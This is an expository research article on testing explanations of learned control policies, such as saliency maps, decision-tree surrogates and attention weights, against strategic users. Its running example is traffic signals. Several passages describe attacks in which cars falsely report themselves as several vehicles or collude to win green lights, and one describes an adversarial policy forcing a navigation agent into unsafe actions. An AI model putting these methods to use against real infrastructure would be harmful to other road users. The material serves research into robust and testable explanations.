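# Do explanations of learned control policies hold up when users act strategically?

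## Learned policies, their explanations and strategic users

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores over time. Researchers have used the method to produce programs that play Go and Atari games, move robots and, mostly in simulation, run traffic signals. The trained program is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose numbers mean little to a human reader. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such programs understandable with heat maps, decision trees, short readable programs and similar aids.

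Researchers normally check explanations of a learned policy against its behaviour in ordinary use. But people may change their behaviour once they notice what the policy responds to. For example, a driver who works out which conditions turn a traffic light green has a reason to create them. An explanation that used to be accurate may then be wrong, or it may still be accurate but do nothing to prevent the abuse.

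### Training on a population of situations

At each step a reinforcement learner observes a *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*. *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (Ault, Hanna and Sharon, 2020) defines these for a signalised junction. The state consists of the current lights and, for each lane, the number of approaching vehicles, the number of stopped vehicles, their waiting time and the average speed of the moving vehicles. An action gives green to a set of movements that do not cross each other. The reward is the reduction in accumulated delay. A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

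One common training method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate a small distance towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for "green to the north" is −10, the step brings a reward of −4, and the best estimate in the next state is −5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the new evidence gives a value of −4 + 0.9 × (−5) = −8.5, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, to −9.85. After many such corrections, the policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

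Every correction comes from a situation that arose in training. A neural network extends the estimates to other situations, but nothing guarantees that they are right there. Performance can therefore depend on the *state distribution*, meaning how often each situation occurs. In *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved three kinds of learned controller from Manhattan traffic to a simulated Los Angeles network. Average travel time worsened by about 52% for one kind, 21% for another and 2% for the third, with a wide spread between cases. On altered Manhattan traffic, it worsened by less than half a percent for all three. The larger losses in Los Angeles came from different roads and traffic, without anyone trying to fool the signals.

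### What an explanation delivers

Researchers have no agreed way of sorting explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and divides them by what they explain and how. For someone who has to rely on an explanation, it is more useful to sort explanations by what the reader receives.

An explanation may rank the features that matter most to a policy. A *saliency map* is a picture of which parts of an input most affect the policy's output. To make one for an Atari game, Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small patch of the screen, ran the policy on the altered image and measured how much its output changed, then repeated this across the whole screen. For numerical inputs, a method called SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to the output. *MARLens* (2024), a visual tool for learned traffic signals, applies SHAP to each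 signal's network. The reader learns which inputs the policy is sensitive to, but has to guess what it would do if several changed at once.

Other methods pick out decisive moments. EDGE, for instance, fits a model that predicts the final reward of a recorded episode and marks the time-steps that matter most to the prediction, so a viewer of a lost game of Pong can see where the loss came from. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) point out in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* that methods that work from recordings depend on the quality of the trajectories collected beforehand, so they have trouble measuring the importance of states that the recordings do not contain. Strategic users are likely to produce such states.

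A *surrogate* is a simple model trained to copy a policy in a form people can read. For one junction in Hangzhou, Xie and colleagues derived a scoring rule from a learned controller called MPLight. The rule gives a set of traffic movements a higher score when the queues feeding it exceed the queues beyond it. It also includes a term for the set's most congested direction, a small bonus for the lights already showing, and a fixed adjustment for each set. The rule's *fidelity*, the share of recorded decisions on which it agreed with the controller, was 93%. However, this was measured on the same recordings used to fit the adjustments, and an older hand-written rule based on the same queue differences already agreed with the controller 81% of the time. Hangzhou was also a favourable case, since rules fitted to MPLight controllers averaged 73% over 35 combinations of road network and traffic.

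Finally, the reader may have the policy itself, in a form its makers designed to be readable. Ault and colleagues' policy scores each set of movements from weighted traffic measurements and gives the green light to the set with the highest score. In a worked example, the westbound movements score 22.53 and the eastbound ones 19.31, so the westbound lights stay green even though cars have piled up in the eastbound left-turn lane. Of the westbound score, 11.04 comes from the speed of cars approaching one lane. Anyone can check that the lights would change without this term, and an engineer who dislikes the result can raise the weight on the eastbound queue.

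Saliency maps, decisive moments and surrogates are *post-hoc explanations*, which people make after training to describe a policy they cannot read directly. These descriptions can disagree with the policy. An *interpretable policy*, such as the scoring formula of Ault and colleagues, can be read directly, so there is no separate description to check against it. The same scoring rule can be either, depending on what controls the junction. It is an interpretable policy if a city installs it, but if the city installs the Hangzhou network and only publishes the rule, the rule is a surrogate and will sometimes be wrong about the lights. In simulation, average travel time was about 2% shorter under the rule than under the network.

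### A signal that one car can exploit

An interpretable policy, or a surrogate with perfect fidelity, does not guarantee that an explanation will hold up when users act strategically. Suppose a traffic signal serves two approaches, A and B, and counts the cars that report their presence by radio. It gives the next green to the approach with the longer reported queue. Three cars wait on A and five on B, so B goes first.

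Now one car on A reports itself as four cars. The other two still report one each, so A's count becomes 2 + 4 = 6 and A goes first. The stated rule predicts the outcome correctly both before and after the false report. It describes the controller perfectly, but drivers can still exploit the controller. If each green lasts 30 seconds, the three drivers on A wait 90 seconds less in total, and the five on B wait 150 seconds more.

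Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) tested something close to this in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*. They simulated cars that could each pose as up to ten vehicles when reporting to traffic signals run by learned policies, and the colluding cars cut their waiting time by 92.5%. They suggest that a car could get past an identity check by carrying several valid digital certificates.

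### Strategic users, adversaries and noise

The car on A is a *strategic user*, someone who chooses what to do or report to get themselves a better outcome from the policy. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) describes the general case, in which people manipulate, report or change features in response to a decision rule to obtain favourable decisions. Users can also act strategically without lying, for example if drivers on A bunched together to arrive as one long queue.

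An *adversary* is someone who aims to make the policy fail, whether or not they gain by it. With three cars on A and five on B, an adversary would do better to invent ten cars on an empty third approach. The signal would then give green to an empty road, which wouldn't help the driver on A. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, simulated an adversary who picks false vehicle data to push the signal's timings as far as possible from what they would have been. Total delay at the junction rose by 19% when the attacker added one false vehicle at a time and by 23% with up to ten. The controller computed its timings by optimisation rather than learning them, but it relied on reported data in the same way.

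*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) formalises the relation between adversarial and strategic users for classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input. An opponent changes an input x by an allowed amount δ, chosen to maximise a utility u(y, f(x + δ)) that depends on the true label y and the label the classifier f assigns. An adversary is the special case of an opponent who values every wrong label equally and the right label at zero. Any other opponent wants some mistakes and is indifferent to the rest.

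The difference matters in practice because preparing for the worst case can reduce accuracy when the worst case doesn't occur. In one of their image-recognition experiments, a classifier trained to resist adversaries was right 45.5% of the time against an adversary. It averaged 69.9% against opponents who gained from only one particular mistake per label, and reached 79.8% with no opponent, where ordinary training would have given 93.1%. These numbers shouldn't be applied to traffic signals, where a user acts repeatedly and each action changes the situations that follow. But the same reasoning applies. A policy that fails against an adversary may be safe enough among self-interested drivers, though anyone who assumes self-interest has to be right about what the drivers want.

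*Random noise* does not depend on what the policy rewards, so much of it has no effect. If a faulty detector miscounts each queue by at most one car, A's three cars and B's five can at worst be counted as a tie at four, whereas the driver's false report puts A ahead every time. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) lists hardware faults, lost data and detection noise as reasons why a signal's traffic data can be wrong. *MDRC* (2026), a method for repairing corrupted readings, treats sensor failures and deliberate attacks as separate causes of the same kind of damage. Xie and colleagues varied their traffic by shifting each car's departure at random by up to a minute either way. This is a reasonable test of ordinary variation, but it does not test what drivers would do on purpose.

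### Three questions to ask of an explanation

Strategic use has not been a central concern of the field. Saulières lists its needs as comparisons between methods, better metrics, user studies and user interfaces. Researchers could improve all of these without learning what happens when users respond to the policy. The traffic signal example suggests three questions that would address this.

An explanation that matches a policy under honest use can become false when users act strategically. For example, "the longer reported queue goes first" and "the approach with more waiting cars goes first" make identical predictions while every car reports honestly. Both then have perfect fidelity, and no amount of honest data can tell them apart, so a surrogate trained on ordinary traffic could have learned either one. Once a car on A claims to be four cars, the second statement wrongly predicts that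 B will go first.

**Does the explanation warn of ways to exploit the policy?** An engineer who reads the word "reported" in an explanation may well ask who does the reporting and whether anything checks it. A saliency map that highlights A's queue count is a much weaker hint, since a good signal should respond to queues. The engineer is looking for an *exploitable pattern*, a regularity in the policy that a user can easily trigger for gain. An explanation may show the regularity, but it usually leaves out how easily a driver can trigger it and what the driver gains, which depend on radios, certificates and travel times. Even a complete explanation of the controller can therefore fail to warn an engineer who lacks this information.

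Publishing a surrogate of a controller's policy saves attackers time and effort, but a determined outsider can build one anyway. A driver on A who knows the rule and can see five cars on B can work out that four is the smallest false report that succeeds, since three would only produce a tie. Without the rule, the driver would have to experiment, or claim ten cars and risk looking suspicious. The colluding cars simulated by Qu and colleagues learned to exploit the signals through practice, without access to their policies, although the researchers estimate that 1,000 rounds of such practice might take at least a year on real roads. The attacker simulated by Huang and colleagues also lacked the controller's logic, and built a decision-tree copy of it from 30 hours of simulated observations. When that copy ran the junction alone, total delay differed from the original's by only 1.5%.

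## Turning an explanation into a claim that can be tested

Many published explanations of learned policies are too vague to test until someone rewrites them as specific predictions. For example, "the queue on approach A influences the traffic signal" is hard to disprove because it is compatible with almost anything the lights do next. A testable version would be "if the reported queue on A rises from three cars to six while B stays at five, A goes first." A single trial could disprove this version, and it also gives an engineer some idea of what a false report would achieve.

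Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, measured how common the vague form was at the time. They found 11 papers, out of 90, that used saliency maps as evidence about what an agent (a program that acts by a learned policy) was doing. Those papers made 46 claims, all of which treated the bright areas of the map as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also explained the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

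The three exceptions provide such evidence because each check could have shown the suspicion behind it to be wrong. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and repeated its old moves. They also turned the triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down. The agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a submarine agent in the game Seaquest had never learned to surface for air. They let it play several more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

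Another claim about Seaquest was that the agent saw a diver and misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that nobody knows what observation would show that an agent had *not* misunderstood something. A testable replacement would be that the agent fires at divers as often as at enemies in the same position. An experimenter could swap a diver for an enemy in otherwise identical scenes and count the shots.

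### How saliency maps are computed

The survey covers four kinds of map. The blurred-patch method of Greydanus and colleagues gives each patch a score:

S = ½ ‖π(x) − π(x′)‖²

Here x is the original screen, x′ is the screen with the patch blurred, and π gives the policy's numerical preferences among actions. *Jacobian saliency* leaves the screen unchanged and uses the derivative of the outputs with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a tiny change in that pixel would affect them. *Object saliency* finds whole objects on the screen, paints over each one with the background colour and records the change in the estimated reward. *Attention saliency* displays weights that the network uses to combine parts of its input.

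These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a traffic signal's score for approach A equals the number of cars waiting there, up to a limit of ten. With twelve cars waiting, the derivative is zero because adding or removing one car doesn't change the score, so A's queue looks irrelevant. But deleting the whole queue lowers the score from ten to zero, which makes the queue look decisive. A driver in that queue gains nothing by reporting a fake thirteenth car, while a driver on a nearly empty approach could gain a lot by reporting nine fake cars.

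Blurring and painting over also produce screens that the game could never show, and the network's response to such screens may mean little. Atrey and colleagues therefore distinguish changes to the pixels from changes to the *game state*, the game's record of where everything is. A *distortion* changes only the pixels. A *semantics-preserving* change alters the game state but keeps the concept under study. For example, a tunnel moved sideways is still a tunnel. A *fat-hand* change disturbs more than the experimenter intended. Atrey and colleagues recommend semantics-preserving changes for testing claims about behaviour.

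Traffic signals call for both kinds of test because drivers can change the controller's input with or without changing the traffic on the road. A car that reports itself as four cars changes only the input, while the arrival of three more real cars changes both. The false report is much like altering the screen image in an Atari game, except that nobody does that in ordinary play, so there the distortion is artificial.

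### Three claims about Atari agents

Atrey and colleagues propose a standard form for claims drawn from a saliency map:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

They tested three such claims with Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game state directly. They made Jacobian, perturbation and object maps for each altered state.

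In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and can open a tunnel that lets the ball reach the top rows. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel. A natural explanation is that the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to send the ball there. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the wall moves. Instead, the tunnel became dimmer when the experimenters shifted the wall to the left and brighter when they shifted it to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. The experimenters concluded that the brightness depended heavily on location.

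This is good evidence against the map but weaker evidence about the agent, because they measured brightness, not where the ball went. The agent might aim at any tunnel even though its map is erratic, or only at tunnels on the side where its own play usually opens them. Counting how often the ball enters a relocated tunnel would distinguish these possibilities. The second would be a concern for strategic use, since the agent's skill would then depend on situations it normally creates for itself.

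The second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. The claim was that the agent had learned to use the score to guide its route. The experimenters altered the display in four ways: they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 time-steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. For each change, they averaged 50 samples of the first 1,000 time-steps. Reward differed from normal play in every case, usually because the agent died early, but the brightness of the score followed nearly the same pattern over time as in normal play.

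For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Even at the highest value, one accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation in the other. Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations were statistically insignificant, but in their appendix all are significant except the one for the frozen score. The relation may well exist, but it is too weak to predict how the agent will play.

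The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent's behavior. An engineer who saw it would have had good reason to ask who could tamper with the display, but could not have learned from the map which kinds of tampering would do the most damage.

The last claim was that the agent identifies nearby enemies and so avoids them. It was based on enemies close to the player seeming to light up more. The experimenters recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved enemies nearer and farther and measured again. With object saliency, they found little relation between distance and brightness in either case. With the blurred-patch maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when nearer in ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero for four of them and weak for the fifth. A viewer of the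 blurred-patch maps could therefore have noticed a real pattern in ordinary play but been wrong to think that distance caused it.

These tests cover two games and agents trained with one algorithm, so they don't show that saliency maps always mislead. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by other means.

### Later tests of behaviour and internal plans

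Saliency maps are still used mostly for exploration. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the lack of systematic, quantitative analyses and tries to provide them. Other researchers test behaviour directly instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on over 33 Atari games, made by changing values in the game's memory. Most variations make the game simpler, so a person should do at least as well as before. If an agent does worse, it was probably relying on a shortcut that the variation removed.

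Experimenters can also change the network's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent the agent's planned route. When they added the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the board, the agent took a different route, and in the examples they examined, its internal plan had changed to match. This is much stronger evidence that the agent plans than a correlation between the patterns and its moves would have been.

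*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of the difference. It is about language models, but the argument applies to any network. Observing a model supports claims about correlations, while changing part of it supports claims about the effect of that change under the conditions tested. Claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different need stronger evidence still. The paper compares the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a false report can be used to tell apart the two signal rules that look the same under honest traffic.

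Some newer methods build prediction into the explanation. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns a graph of causes and effects for an agent and evaluates, among other things, how well the graph predicts behaviour in four standard tasks. But experts have to choose the variables beforehand, and if they list "queue" without separating reported cars from real ones, the graph omits the distinction that matters here. Explanations can also leave out time. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) includes a disruption at a simulated traffic signal, designed to expose what explanations of a single moment miss.

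### Learning an explanation by disturbing the policy

Atrey and colleagues began with a human guess and tested it. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) disturb the policy first, then use a program to derive the explanation from the results. While a trained policy runs, they add a small random shift to each action before it takes effect. From many such episodes, they learn a model with two variables, the total reward Y and a single number Z that summarises the states and actions. They assume that Y equals αZ plus random noise, where α is the strength of the effect.

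Two learned functions connect the full system to this small model. The function τ turns a recorded episode into a value of Z, and ω turns a set of action shifts into a shift in Z. Suppose, for example, that an extra unit of force adds two points of reward early in an episode and subtracts one late in the episode. Shifts of 0.3 early and 0.1 late then combine into a shift in Z of 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. With α = 1, the small model predicts half a point more reward, and running the policy with those shifts tests whether the reward rises by that much.

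Kekić and colleagues require this agreement for the whole spread of outcomes as well as for the average, and call it *interventional consistency*. For every set of shifts i, the two routes should lead to the same distribution:

(Z, Y) from real episodes with shifts i = (Z, Y) from the small model with shift ω(i)

Training minimizes the average mismatch. To keep the result readable in the control tasks, τ and ω are restricted to sums of separate contributions, one for each variable, range of values and moment in the episode. A reader can then plot these contributions as a heat map, which might show, for example, that holding an arm back at a given moment contributes to a high reward.

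They also prove that only one explanation can match exactly for every possible shift, apart from a change of scale or an added constant. The proof assumes, among other things, that noise adds to each variable and that the noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards. On ten artificial systems built to have an exact solution, the method found the right answer with almost no mismatch. In real control tasks the match is only approximate, so the proof doesn't rule out a different explanation that fits about as well.

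The method still revealed faults that the total reward alone would not have shown. One policy for swinging a pendulum upright did better clockwise than counterclockwise, although the task is symmetrical. For a second policy, the explanation suggested that more torque in the negative direction would help, especially late in the episode. Recordings showed that the pendulum kept tipping over the other way, and the policy then swung it through a full turn to recover. A simulated table-tennis robot earned little reward when its arm swung forward too early. It also did poorly with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net, and the positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this.

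An opponent could use that last finding by playing short, wide balls. But Kekić and colleagues shifted only the robot's actions, not the ball's path, so their consistency test covers only the effects of the robot's own moves. Their findings about difficult balls depend on the variety of balls the launcher supplied. The direct test would be to aim balls at the supposed weak spot and count the misses.

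At a junction, randomly changing the lights could show which switching decisions matter most for delay, but learning the effect of false reports requires changing the reports. Small random changes to the reports are a weak test, because a driver will look for the change that benefits them most.

### A traffic signal with attention weights

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues, July 2026) presents a learned traffic signal that comes with its own explanation. The network receives the traffic in each lane as a separate item, along with the timing of the signal's phases (the sets of movements that get a green light together). An attention mechanism assigns weights to the items and combines them in proportion to those weights. According to Kwesiga and colleagues, the resulting table of weights measures the direct influence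 of the phases on particular traffic volumes and queues. A fixed rule blocks invalid phase changes. In simulation, the signal produced less delay than the leading alternatives, and Kwesiga and colleagues write that its attention weights "align precisely with established traffic engineering principles".

An input with a small weight can have more influence than one with a large weight. Suppose a network gives one lane a weight of 0.9 and a second lane a weight of 0.1, then multiplies each weight by the strength of that lane's signal. If the signals have strengths of 1 and 20, the first lane contributes 0.9 and the second contributes 2, so the second has more than twice the influence. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that also covers explanation methods, warns that attention weights often disagree with measures that use derivatives, and that very different weights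 can lead to the same prediction. In *STAR* (2026), researchers altered the internal state of a robot-control model, and its attention maps looked much the same afterwards.

Attention can still respond to the right things. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) reports that simulated driving agents increased their attention to other road users by 77% under threat. That figure comes from the 16 scenarios where attention tracked risk most closely, so it overstates the usual effect. A controller could also have sensible-looking weights but decide on other grounds. A simple check would be to replace the learned weights with equal ones and count how often the controller selects a different signal phase. If the phase rarely differs, the weights explain little about the controller's decisions.

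The engineering principles presumably include giving green to the approach with more demand. In the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend, the claim would be that lane queues are salient because the controller has learned to recognise heavier demand, resulting in an earlier green for the longer queue. Suppose the queue counts come from radio reports, as they did for the signals that Qu and colleagues attacked. If one of three cars on A falsely reports itself as four, the network receives the same numbers as it would from six cars reporting truthfully. With everything else equal, it must compute the same weights and the same preferences among phases.

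A claim that the weights follow demand therefore predicts that the false report will succeed whenever six real cars would have been given the green. An engineer watching the weights would see them shift towards A, as they should for a longer queue, and would have no reason to suspect anything. The rule against invalid phase changes wouldn't help either, because giving green to A is valid. The prediction is less certain if the signal also has a detector in the road. The report would then show six cars and the detector three. Such a mismatch is rare when reports are honest, so the weights seen in ordinary traffic would be little help in predicting the outcome.

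The paper's abstract describes an evaluation of delay in simulation and mentions no test with false reports. A test could start the simulation three times from the same moment: with three accurately reported cars on A, with six accurately reported cars, and with three cars reported as six because one claims to be four. If the inputs match, the second and third runs must begin with the same preferences, so any difference between them would appear later. Real cars drive away on green, but invented ones can stay in the count for as long as someone keeps reporting them. The signal might then stay green for an empty lane, and the test could measure the extra delay this causes on B.

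### Writing the claim down

The form that Atrey and colleagues recommend doesn't specify who can change the inputs. This omission matters little in a game that one program plays alone, but at a junction, the tests worth running depend on who can change the inputs. The table below adds this information and gives the full claim for the two-approach signal.

| Part of the claim | What to write | Example |
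|---|---|---|
| Situations covered | The conditions in which the claim should hold, including those that users could create | One to ten reported cars on each approach, with honest or false reports |
| Who controls each input | The person or device behind each number, and any check on it | Drivers control the reported counts, and nothing compares them with the road |
| Predicted response | What the policy does when one named input changes and the rest stay the same | Raising A's reported count from three to six, with B at five, gives A the next green |
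| Refuting result | The outcome that would show the claim to be false, chosen before the test | B goes first in more than 5 of 100 trials, half with real extra cars and half with invented ones |

The limit of five failures allows for a learned policy that doesn't follow its rule perfectly. Only the fifty trials with invented cars can rule out the rival claim that the signal serves the approach where more cars are actually waiting.

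## Measuring fidelity in the situations strategic users create

A claim such as "raising A's reported count from three to six gives A the next green" covers one change to one input, but a surrogate makes a prediction for every state the policy might encounter. There are far too many states to check, so researchers measure the surrogate's fidelity on a sample, and the result depends heavily on where the sample comes from.

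### Fitting a surrogate to a policy

The simplest way to make a surrogate is to run the policy, record each state and the action the policy chose, and train a small model, such as a decision tree, to predict the action from the state. This works well if the surrogate is only used on states like the recorded ones.

Researchers often test a surrogate by letting it control the system, and its errors can then compound. Suppose a tree that copies a driving policy steers slightly too far left on a bend. The car is now nearer the verge than the policy ever drove it. The recordings contain no such state, so the tree's next action is little better than a guess. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, report that a copy that errs with probability ε in the states the original visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes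 over T steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 20, that is up to four mistakes, compared with 0.2 if errors did not compound. They also give a formula for a case in which the copy predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one, which gives about 1.9 mistakes on average with the same numbers.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which gathers data from the states that the copy itself reaches:

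1. Run the policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train a surrogate on the recordings.
3. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
4. Query the policy in each of those states and record the action it would have taken.
5. Add these pairs to the earlier data, train a new surrogate on everything, and return to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the surrogate that performs best on separate validation data.

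If ε is now the surrogate's error rate in the states it reaches itself, its total performance over T steps falls short of the original policy's by at most uTε, where u is the largest drop in performance that one wrong action can cause if the original policy takes over immediately afterwards. This bound is much smaller than T²ε when the original policy can recover from a mistake within a few steps, but no better when one mistake can hurt performance in all the remaining steps.

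Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use DAgger to copy a policy into a decision tree. To explain an action, they take the tests along the tree's path to that action and have a language model put them into sentences. In a simulated rescue task, for example, a path that only tests whether rooms have been explored suggests that the agent is searching and ignoring the rubble it can see. If the tree misrepresents the policy, the sentences will too. VIPER, another tree-fitting method, builds on DAgger and gives more weight to states where a mistake has worse consequences.

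At a junction, the installed network usually stays in control, and drivers create the new states. DAgger run on honest traffic would never produce a car that is falsely reported as four cars, however many rounds it took. But the same procedure can cover false reports if simulated strategic drivers supply the states in step 3. It may also need fewer rounds. Ordinary DAgger needs repeated rounds because each new surrogate reaches different states, whereas drivers respond to the installed policy, which refitting the surrogate does not change. If the city publishes the surrogate, though, drivers may learn from it and change their behaviour again.

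All of this requires someone who can query the policy in any state, such as a city that owns its controller. An outside auditor who only has recordings cannot do it.

### Why fidelity depends on who uses the system

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, use the standard formula for fidelity:

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1{π̂(s) = π(s)}

S is the set of test states, |S| is their number, π is the policy and π̂ is the surrogate. The term in braces is 1 if the policy and surrogate choose the same action in state s and 0 otherwise. The formula does not specify how to choose S. If the test states come from ordinary use, rare states barely affect the result.

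To see what happens when use changes, let d(s) be the share of ordinary decisions that the policy makes in state s, and let E be the set of states in which the surrogate is wrong. Its ordinary error share e is the sum of d(s) over E. Strategic use changes the shares to d′(s). If no state becomes more than k times as common, then d′(s) ≤ k d(s) for every state, and the new error share e′ satisfies

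e′ = Σ d′(s) ≤ k Σ d(s) = ke

with both sums taken over E.

Suppose the policy at the two-approach signal follows the reported counts, while the surrogate predicts that the approach with more cars actually waiting goes first. In ordinary traffic, faulty radios make the surrogate wrong in 2% of decisions, so e = 0.02 and fidelity is 98%. Drivers then discover that false reports work, and the states in which the surrogate is wrong become 20 times as common. Although neither the policy nor the surrogate has changed, the surrogate is now wrong in 20 × 0.02 = 0.40 of decisions, and its fidelity is 60%.

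The bound is a worst case, reached only if every state where the surrogate errs becomes k times as common. That need not happen, because drivers are looking for shorter waits, not for the surrogate's mistakes. For example, if drivers bunched together to arrive as one long queue, this surrogate would still predict the lights correctly. Still, there is some reason to expect the surrogate to err where drivers can exploit the policy, because a small model tends to keep a policy's broad pattern and lose its odd exceptions, and drivers may be able to use those exceptions.

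If a state never occurs in ordinary use, d(s) is zero and no finite k covers its appearance. If all radios were honest, the surrogate above would score 100%, but its fidelity could still fall by any amount when radios acted strategically. Sampling adds further uncertainty, because a surrogate that makes no mistakes in 500 independently chosen states could still have a true error rate of about 0.6% (the usual 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of states). With k = 20, its error rate under strategic use could then reach 12%.

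Instead of running new tests, an auditor might try giving more weight to the ordinary states that strategic use would make common. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies similar reweighting to models that estimate how much each input contributes to a policy's behaviour. The training data come partly from earlier versions of the policy, so each sample is weighted by its relevance to the current one. According to the paper, estimates may be poor for states with too few samples. In the traffic example, the policy and the surrogate would disagree in about 20 of 1,000 ordinary decisions, and those 20 would have to represent 40% of strategic use. Reweighting also cannot correct for states that are missing from the data.

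### Explanation graphs under attack

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) measured an explanation's fidelity with and without an attack. Their main task was Navigation 2, a simulation in which an agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They trained the agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning method.

xSRL explains a policy with a graph, extending *CAPS*, an earlier method by McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022). CAPS takes fewer than 500 recorded time-steps and groups similar states into clusters. Each cluster becomes a node with a short description, and arrows between nodes show the agent's actions and the probability of each transition. A graph with more nodes follows the policy more closely but is harder to read, so CAPS penalises size when it chooses the clusters. xSRL adds to each node an estimate of future reward and an estimate of the risk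 of breaking a safety rule.

The researchers used the first graph to plan an attack. They identified the states with an estimated risk above a threshold, then ran the agent for another 500 episodes. In some of those states, they forced it to take harmful actions chosen by a separately trained adversarial policy. With an attack rate of 50%, the agent's safety fell by about 72%. A second graph, drawn from the attacked episodes, lets a developer compare the agent's behaviour before and during the attack.

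They also tested three protected agents. Two of them, AdvExRL and RRL-MF, hand control to a separate safety policy when the estimated risk is too high. The third, SQRL, learns the task and the safety rules together. The researchers measured fidelity over about 2,000 time steps for each agent and averaged the results over five graphs.

| Agent | Actions predicted correctly | Error in risk estimate | Error in reward estimate |
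|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no attack | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| SAC, 50% attack | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| Protected by AdvExRL | 34.25% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Protected by RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

The introduction to xSRL states that error in risk estimation is less than 33.5% even under attack, but only AdvExRL meets that figure. The graph correctly identified which policy was in control 94.7% of the time for RRL-MF and 59.2% for AdvExRL, the two agents with a separate safety policy. But the task policy made most of RRL-MF's decisions, so always guessing "task policy" would also have scored well for that agent.

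Shefin and colleagues attribute the fall from 63.4% to 42.8% to the agent behaving less consistently under attack. They may be right, but they don't report how consistent the agent's own choices were, and the actions forced by the attacker could also explain the fall. If the policy always turns right in some state and the attacker forces a left turn half the time, no single prediction can be correct more than half the time, however consistent the policy is. Forced actions could account for the entire fall if they made up about a third of the recorded steps and the graph predicted none of them, but still predicted 63.4% of the rest (63.4% × 0.675 = 42.8%).

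Coarse grouping could also lower fidelity. If a node covers ten equally common states, and the policy goes left in six and right in four, the graph can match the policy at most 60% of the time there, even though the policy always takes the same action in a given state. This may help explain why fidelity was only 63.4% before any attack. Movement in Navigation 2 is continuous, so the percentages also depend on how similar two movements must be to count as a match.

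These causes can be separated by experiment. To measure the policy's consistency, an experimenter would query it many times in the same state and record how often it chooses its most common action. The average over all test states is the highest fidelity that any explanation could reach by predicting one action per state:

F_max = average over s of max π(a|s)

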